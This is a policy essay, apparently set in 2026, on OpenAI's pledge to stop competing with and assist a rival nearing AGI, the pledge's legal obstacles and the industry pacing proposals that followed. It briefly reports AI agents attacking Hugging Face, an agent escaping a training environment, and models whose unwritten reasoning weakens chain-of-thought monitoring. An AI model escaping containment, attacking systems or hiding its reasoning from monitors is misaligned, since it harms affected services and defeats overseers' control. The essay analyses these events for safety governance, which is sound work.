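Sharing safety research is easy because developers already share some. In The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before working to reassure the public about safety. He also hoped other labs would build on OpenAI's method of writing safety cases. But OpenAI can do all this while competing as hard as ever, so these steps alone wouldn't fulfil the pledge.

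OpenAI could fulfil the other half of the promise, to stop competing, by halting its own models. Competition law may matter less if it does this alone. Hua and Belfield considered the clause a unilateral statement, which EU law on anticompetitive agreements doesn't cover, and a company is generally free to stop making a product. But if OpenAI *agreed* with Anthropic to stop, the two would be close to dividing up a market, which competition authorities treat as one of the most serious offences. The Charter's promise of "case-by-case agreements" therefore creates a legal risk that stopping without an agreement would avoid. OpenAI might do best to stop first, announce it publicly, and negotiate only over the help it would give.

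OpenAI would also need to decide which work to stop. If it stopped only racing to build AGI, it could keep selling ChatGPT with its existing models and pay its bills. If it also gave up the products that compete with the rival's, it would lose the income that pays for the staff and computing power it was meant to lend.

Under item 13 of the memorandum, the company must provide, free of charge, the employees, research and technology that the foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the foundation's board decides if the two disagree. The Charter counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others to build beneficial AGI. So the foundation could ask for fifty safety researchers and send them to a rival, even if the company's managers objected. OpenAI surely didn't intend this when it signed, and the company would argue that the request was unreasonable. The researchers would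 also have to agree, and the two companies would need rules about what those researchers could tell their old colleagues, because competitors who share commercial plans risk an antitrust case.

Item 13 is less helpful for handing over models and methods, because it requires any sharing of advanced research to "preserve the value of the intellectual property", and giving a model to a competitor would destroy much of that value. Microsoft is another obstacle because it has rights to OpenAI's technology. Not For Private Gain notes that, since the restructuring, those rights no longer exclude AGI. Microsoft might object if OpenAI gave away something Microsoft had paid to use. A rival might also worry that its joint work with OpenAI's researchers would end up with Microsoft.

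OpenAI has far more computing power to lend than it did when it made the pledge. In 2017 it had 600 GPUs, which would have made no difference to Google. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in Investor.bg's *Приходите на OpenAI са надхвърлили 20 млрд. долара през 2025 г* that it was using 1.9 gigawatts by 2025, up from 0.6 the year before. But she said OpenAI prefers partnerships to owning its computers, so much of this capacity belongs to other companies. Those companies would have to let the rival use it, and some of them compete with the rival or already supply it. Friar said OpenAI writes flexibility into its contracts, but she was referring to the choice of suppliers and types of hardware. The rival's software would also have to run on the borrowed hardware, and moving a large training run to unfamiliar chips can take months.

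Some of the people who would decide have a financial stake in these contracts. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all hold shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion deal with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. If honoring the pledge meant cancelling or reassigning part of that deal, Altman and D'Angelo should probably leave the vote to others.

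A merger, which OpenAI said in 2019 it was willing to consider, is the hardest form of assistance. The foundation would have to approve it in writing under item 7 and give Bonta 21 days' notice under item 19. He could hire experts at the foundation's expense and go to court before the deal closed, though he has no explicit veto. Competition authorities would face a merger between two of the three leading developers. They could quote OpenAI, which wrote on 30 November 2026 that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power".

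Delaware law normally requires shareholders to approve a merger. With one vote per share, the foundation, which holds 26%, would need support from about a third of the other shares. It could get that support if the terms are good, since investors might prefer owning part of the leading company to owning all of one that is behind. Anthropic's shareholders would probably have to agree too, and they would be taking on a competitor's debts and contracts while their own company was ahead.

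OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public, reportedly in 2027 or sooner, would make the pledge harder to carry out. In 2019 OpenAI could ask a small group of investors to sign away their objections, but it can't do that with millions of people who buy shares through a broker. It could still warn them in the prospectus that it might one day stop competing. A clear warning would give the pledge more legal weight than it has now, because buyers would find it hard to complain later that they hadn't been told. If buyers believed the warning, it would also lower the share price. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's power over the board and the committee's contractual rights will survive the listing.

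## Why the pledge has not been invoked and what OpenAI proposes now

OpenAI has to deal with its boards, contracts and shareholders only if someone tries to invoke the pledge, and nobody at the company is publicly known to have tried. Its leaders don't seem to have discussed the pledge in public since February 2023, when Altman summarised it in *Planning for AGI and beyond*.

The closest thing to a later endorsement of the pledge is Brockman's remark that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes the remark but doesn't make clear when he said it. He meant that OpenAI's mission is for AGI to go well, whoever builds it. The assist clause rests on the same premise, but Brockman didn't say OpenAI should step aside for anyone.

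Altman defended OpenAI's loyalty to its founding mission in May 2026, when he testified in Musk's lawsuit. He argued that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). This argument does not address when OpenAI should let somebody else build AGI.

So the reason the pledge has gone unused has to be inferred. There are at least five possible reasons, and more than one could be true.

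### No rival qualified, or none stood out

Perhaps no rival ever met all four conditions, which would explain OpenAI's silence. That explanation fits the evidence well until the summer of 2026. OpenAI was ahead of everyone until early 2024, and before autumn 2026 probably no rival had an even chance of building AGI within the next two years. The explanation fits less well after that, because the November forecasts made it arguable that Anthropic met the timing condition.

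A company that meant to keep its promise and thought AGI was about two years away would also have started preparing. OpenAI hasn't disclosed any preparations. It may have made some privately, but it would have had little reason to hide them.

The pledge's conditions are vague enough that no outsider can prove OpenAI broke it, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI never invoked it. If people had tried to apply the conditions and found them too vague, there should be some trace of the attempt, such as a director who thought Anthropic qualified and a colleague who disagreed. None has surfaced, even in the sworn testimony about the merger talks of November 2023. The vague wording also allowed OpenAI to act before a rival's odds reached 50%.

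If leads were too short to single out one project, we would expect OpenAI to lose interest in helping a leader once rivals began trading places in 2024, and to look for a remedy that doesn't depend on knowing who is ahead, which is roughly what it did. When rivals took first place from OpenAI on Epoch's index, they led by between two and ten weeks of progress, too little to say with much confidence who would finish first. Amodei similarly wrote in his November essay that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

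But the clause doesn't set a minimum lead. Short leads made the pledge less useful, but OpenAI could still have decided that it and Anthropic were about level and offered to join forces. In 2019 it had said it was willing to do this with a value-aligned organisation.

### Money and rivalry

If money was the obstacle, the pledge should have weakened as OpenAI took on more investors. The first investors don't fit this pattern, since OpenAI restated the pledge in 2019 and had them sign an agreement that the Charter came first. Later investors do fit it, since neither OpenAI's restructuring proposal of December 2024 nor the principles it published in April 2026 mentioned the Charter. By May 2026 OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, and it, Anthropic and Musk's AI company were all planning to sell shares to the public, according to Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026).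 That would have been an unusual time to tell investors that OpenAI might stop competing with Anthropic.

*OpenAI Report Card* argues that the directors who are supposed to protect the nonprofit's mission are also trying to raise the company's valuation. That is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show how the directors would vote on a request to help a rival, because nobody is known to have made one.

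OpenAI paused some of its training more than once in 2026 and shelved a finished model, so it doesn't always put revenue first. But this is only weak evidence that it would honor the pledge, because a pause of a few weeks delays income, while assisting a rival could end it.

Anthropic faced similar pressure. thezvi noted that Anthropic wrote in its investor filing that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". The company apparently wanted to keep its chief executive's essay separate from its business plan. Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next model soon after the shares went on sale.

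### From one winner to many

OpenAI may also have changed its mind about what is safe. In 2018 it feared a race to AGI, and its remedy was to stop competing and help the rival. If it now fears a single winner more than a race, helping a rival win would seem dangerous. In that case, one would expect OpenAI to state its new view, propose a replacement for the clause and explain why it changed course. It has done the first two but has not explained the change.

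The shift began with a proposal compatible with the pledge. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever called for coordination among the leading developers. They suggested that governments could set up a project that many AI efforts would join, or that developers could agree to limit how fast AI capability grew each year. They also proposed an international authority, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to inspect the most powerful systems and require audits.

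The joint project resembles a larger version of the assist clause, because several developers would stop racing and work together, though nobody would need to decide who was ahead. The yearly limit is less like the clause, since every company would keep working on its own models. Altman had repeated the 2018 pledge three months earlier, so at that point he seems to have seen coordination as an addition to it.

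By 2026 OpenAI was describing its plans without mentioning the pledge. On 26 April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that OpenAI would at times need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work".

This is much weaker than the assist clause. Altman wrote that OpenAI *expects* to collaborate, whereas the Charter *commits* it to assist. An unsolved safety problem would trigger the collaboration, regardless of who was ahead, and OpenAI would continue its own work afterwards. The new version is broader in one respect, since OpenAI could collaborate with a developer that was neither close to AGI nor especially careful.

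Altman's post didn't delete the clause, although readers could easily think it did because the new principles omit it. OpenAI still had the clause online on 16 August 2026, and introduced the Charter there as the principles "we use".

In the same post, Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". As an example of a past change of mind, he said that OpenAI's early worry about releasing GPT-2 had been misplaced. He gave no reason for leaving out the assist clause, though the post was the obvious place to explain if he had concluded that helping a single project win was dangerous.

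He and OpenAI did argue against concentrated power over the following months. In June, OpenAI wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". In August, Altman warned on a podcast about a few powerful companies dominating AI. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* described his remarks as presumably referring to Amodei. On 30 November, OpenAI wrote that it wanted an ecosystem "in which many companies can succeed", rather than a race with a "sole winner".

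Even this view changed during the year. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* pointed out that in April Altman wanted to spread power by giving everyone access to AI, and did not propose having competing providers. OpenAI could have met that goal as the main provider. By November, it explicitly favoured having several providers.

It is hard to tell a sincere change of mind from a convenient one here. The Charter had a warning about concentrated power from the start, only a few lines above the assist clause, so OpenAI once thought the two were compatible. The newer view also gives OpenAI a reason to keep competing, which is what its investors want. The Decoder read the April principles partly as a justification for decisions OpenAI had made for business reasons. On the other hand, a company that cared only about money would be unlikely to propose limits on its own models. (It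 might, if the limits held back its competitors just as much.)

### The pacing proposals

Between September and November 2026, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic called for pacing, which means developing AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up.

On 6 September, days after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki published the essay "An Alien Mind". Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that he asked for "extreme caution" and supported voluntary slowdowns until labs had shared safety standards. According to Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026), he argued that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

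Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* later that month. He gave two reasons for pacing the frontier. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, he wrote, and agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He thought that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than the ones in that attack, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

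He proposed three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators employee-like access.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that this step only let others watch what Anthropic was doing, while slowing down always depended on someone else. The criticism was fair in September, but Anthropic's later decision to delay pretraining partly answers it.

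Altman agreed with Amodei about pacing and promised that OpenAI would let evaluators in too. In a longer statement reported by the Free Press Journal, he stressed that pacing didn't mean stopping and that it was worth the trade-offs. He and Amodei differed on how much companies could do on their own. Amodei thought some kinds of coordination would need government help because of competition law. Altman thought labs should first do what they could without it, and saw international coordination as the clearest case for government support.

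On 22 November Pachocki proposed more specifically, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, that developers agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they would have to achieve before going past it. His example of such an achievement was a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out. Brockman explained in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that more advanced models may do more of their thinking without writing it down, which would leave less to monitor.

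Pachocki was most worried about AI improving pretraining. OpenAI's models had suddenly begun solving open problems in mathematics after a modest fall in perplexity, and he thought something similar could happen in AI research as soon as 2027. He doubted that safety work would speed up enough to keep up.

Eight days later OpenAI adopted his idea as company policy. Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and wanted developers to prove that their safeguards were enough before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor the models. Altman called this "not a natural position for me to be excited about" in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces.

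On the same day, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei asked Congress to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model to help with research on the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. OpenAI's proposal would instead limit how capable models become.

Anthropic already delays its own new frontier models by 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei was therefore asking for a legal minimum at least four times as long as the delay Anthropic had chosen for itself. The two positions are consistent if he thinks 14 days is the longest Anthropic can wait while its competitors don't wait at all.

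### What the September pause cost

OpenAI's pauses in August and September give a rough idea of how much time it thinks it can spare. The September pause came after an AI agent escaped from a training environment. According to Brockman, OpenAI also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint.

OpenAI did not say in its November post how long the September pause lasted. It must have ended by late November for at least some models, because thezvi noted in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released new versions of its two main models, Astra and Sol.

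OpenAI said the pause came at "a real competitive cost". A pause of several weeks would matter little to a company that thought it was a year ahead. So if OpenAI meant that it lost ground, and not only sales, it must have thought its lead was far shorter than a year. The public scores also suggest a short lead, with GPT-6 Astra about seven weeks ahead at most when it came out.

The pause is weaker evidence of how much ground OpenAI was willing to lose. An agent had just escaped, and continuing could have led to another incident like the one at Hugging Face, so stopping may have been less damaging to OpenAI than carrying on. OpenAI also mentioned the setback while arguing for shared standards, which gave it a reason to make the setback sound large.

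Amodei similarly called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American labs are so close together. If both companies think a few weeks is a lot to give up, neither is likely to take a year for safety work on its own.

### When everyone stops at the same line

Shared limits work better than the assist clause when the leading lab is only weeks ahead. Suppose Anthropic is three weeks ahead of OpenAI and five weeks ahead of Google, and adequate safety work takes six months. If OpenAI drops out and helps Anthropic, Anthropic's lead over its nearest competitor grows from three weeks to five. If all three have agreed to stop at the same limit until they finish the safety work, each has the full six months.

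Nobody has to decide who is ahead, forecast AGI or trust a competitor's values. The followers also don't have to give up their own attempts to build AGI, so their shareholders and staff have less reason to object.

The leader would lose at most its lead, five weeks in this example, because the others can catch up while it waits. A developer a year ahead could lose a year, so it would have a much stronger reason to refuse. Shared limits are therefore easiest to agree on when leads are short, which is also when the assist clause helps least.

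Shared limits wouldn't end the race, however. If all three developers finished the safety work in the same month, they would resume development as close together as before and need another limit later. OpenAI's proposal allows for this with successive thresholds. OpenAI also acknowledges that applying them will need "some degree of judgment", so people would still argue about what counts as sufficient, as they would about what counts as safety-conscious.

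### Where to draw the line

Perplexity has some advantages as the basis for a limit. Developers can measure it throughout pretraining, so they could stop before finishing a model that was too capable. Perplexity also reflects improvements in efficiency. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, considers it a much better measure than computing power because developers are learning to get more from the same number of chips.

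The largest weakness of a log-perplexity limit is that it ignores what happens after pretraining. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's log-perplexity, OpenAI could still have built something close to GPT-5.2, since the two appear to have almost the same score. Pachocki wants to use other measurements as well, but he didn't say which ones.

It is also hard to choose the limit, because developers don't know which capabilities a given score would rule out. Pachocki doesn't know which new capabilities to expect at 0.68 to 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, pointed out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

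The scale becomes harder to use as models improve. No model can predict text perfectly, so log-perplexity has a minimum above zero, and nobody knows what it is. Pachocki expects small improvements near that minimum to correspond to large gains in intelligence. Limits set at equal intervals would then allow larger and larger jumps in intelligence from one to the next.

### Who would enforce it

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers complied, or what would happen to those that didn't. OpenAI's 2026 proposal is weaker in this respect than its 2023 one, which at least included an international inspector.

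Outside evaluators could do some of the checking. On 16 November OpenAI began a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Evaluators could fairly easily measure a model's perplexity on an agreed text, but it would be harder to make sure that a company had shown them every model. They also couldn't punish a company that crossed the limit.

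Developers have been more willing to support pacing than to sign an agreement on it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed Amodei's September essay. But Infobae found no signed agreement on Pachocki's limits the day after he proposed them. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google is among the leading developers, so it could undo much of the benefit of pacing if it didn't take part.

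Musk's support was also qualified. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow down but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them might prevent misuse by customers, but it wouldn't stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one, which is what Amodei and Pachocki most want to slow.

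Laws could solve the problem of voluntary agreements within the United States, but they also have critics. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, argued that Amodei had said a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. He also thought that regulating a few large labs would let them write the rules and shut out newcomers. The second point matters for OpenAI, which now says it wants many companies to succeed.

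The US government hasn't shown much interest in slowing down. Alberto reports that Trump rejected the idea in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back. Alberto concluded that a coordinated slowdown probably wouldn't happen.

Amodei puts American developers' lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most, which limits how long they could slow down without China. If each of his waiting periods delayed American progress by its full length, two to six of them would use up that lead. This estimate is pessimistic, since researchers could keep working during the wait and Chinese developers might fall behind for other reasons. On this estimate, though, American companies could wait at only a few thresholds before they had to bring China into the agreement or decide whether to keep waiting without it.
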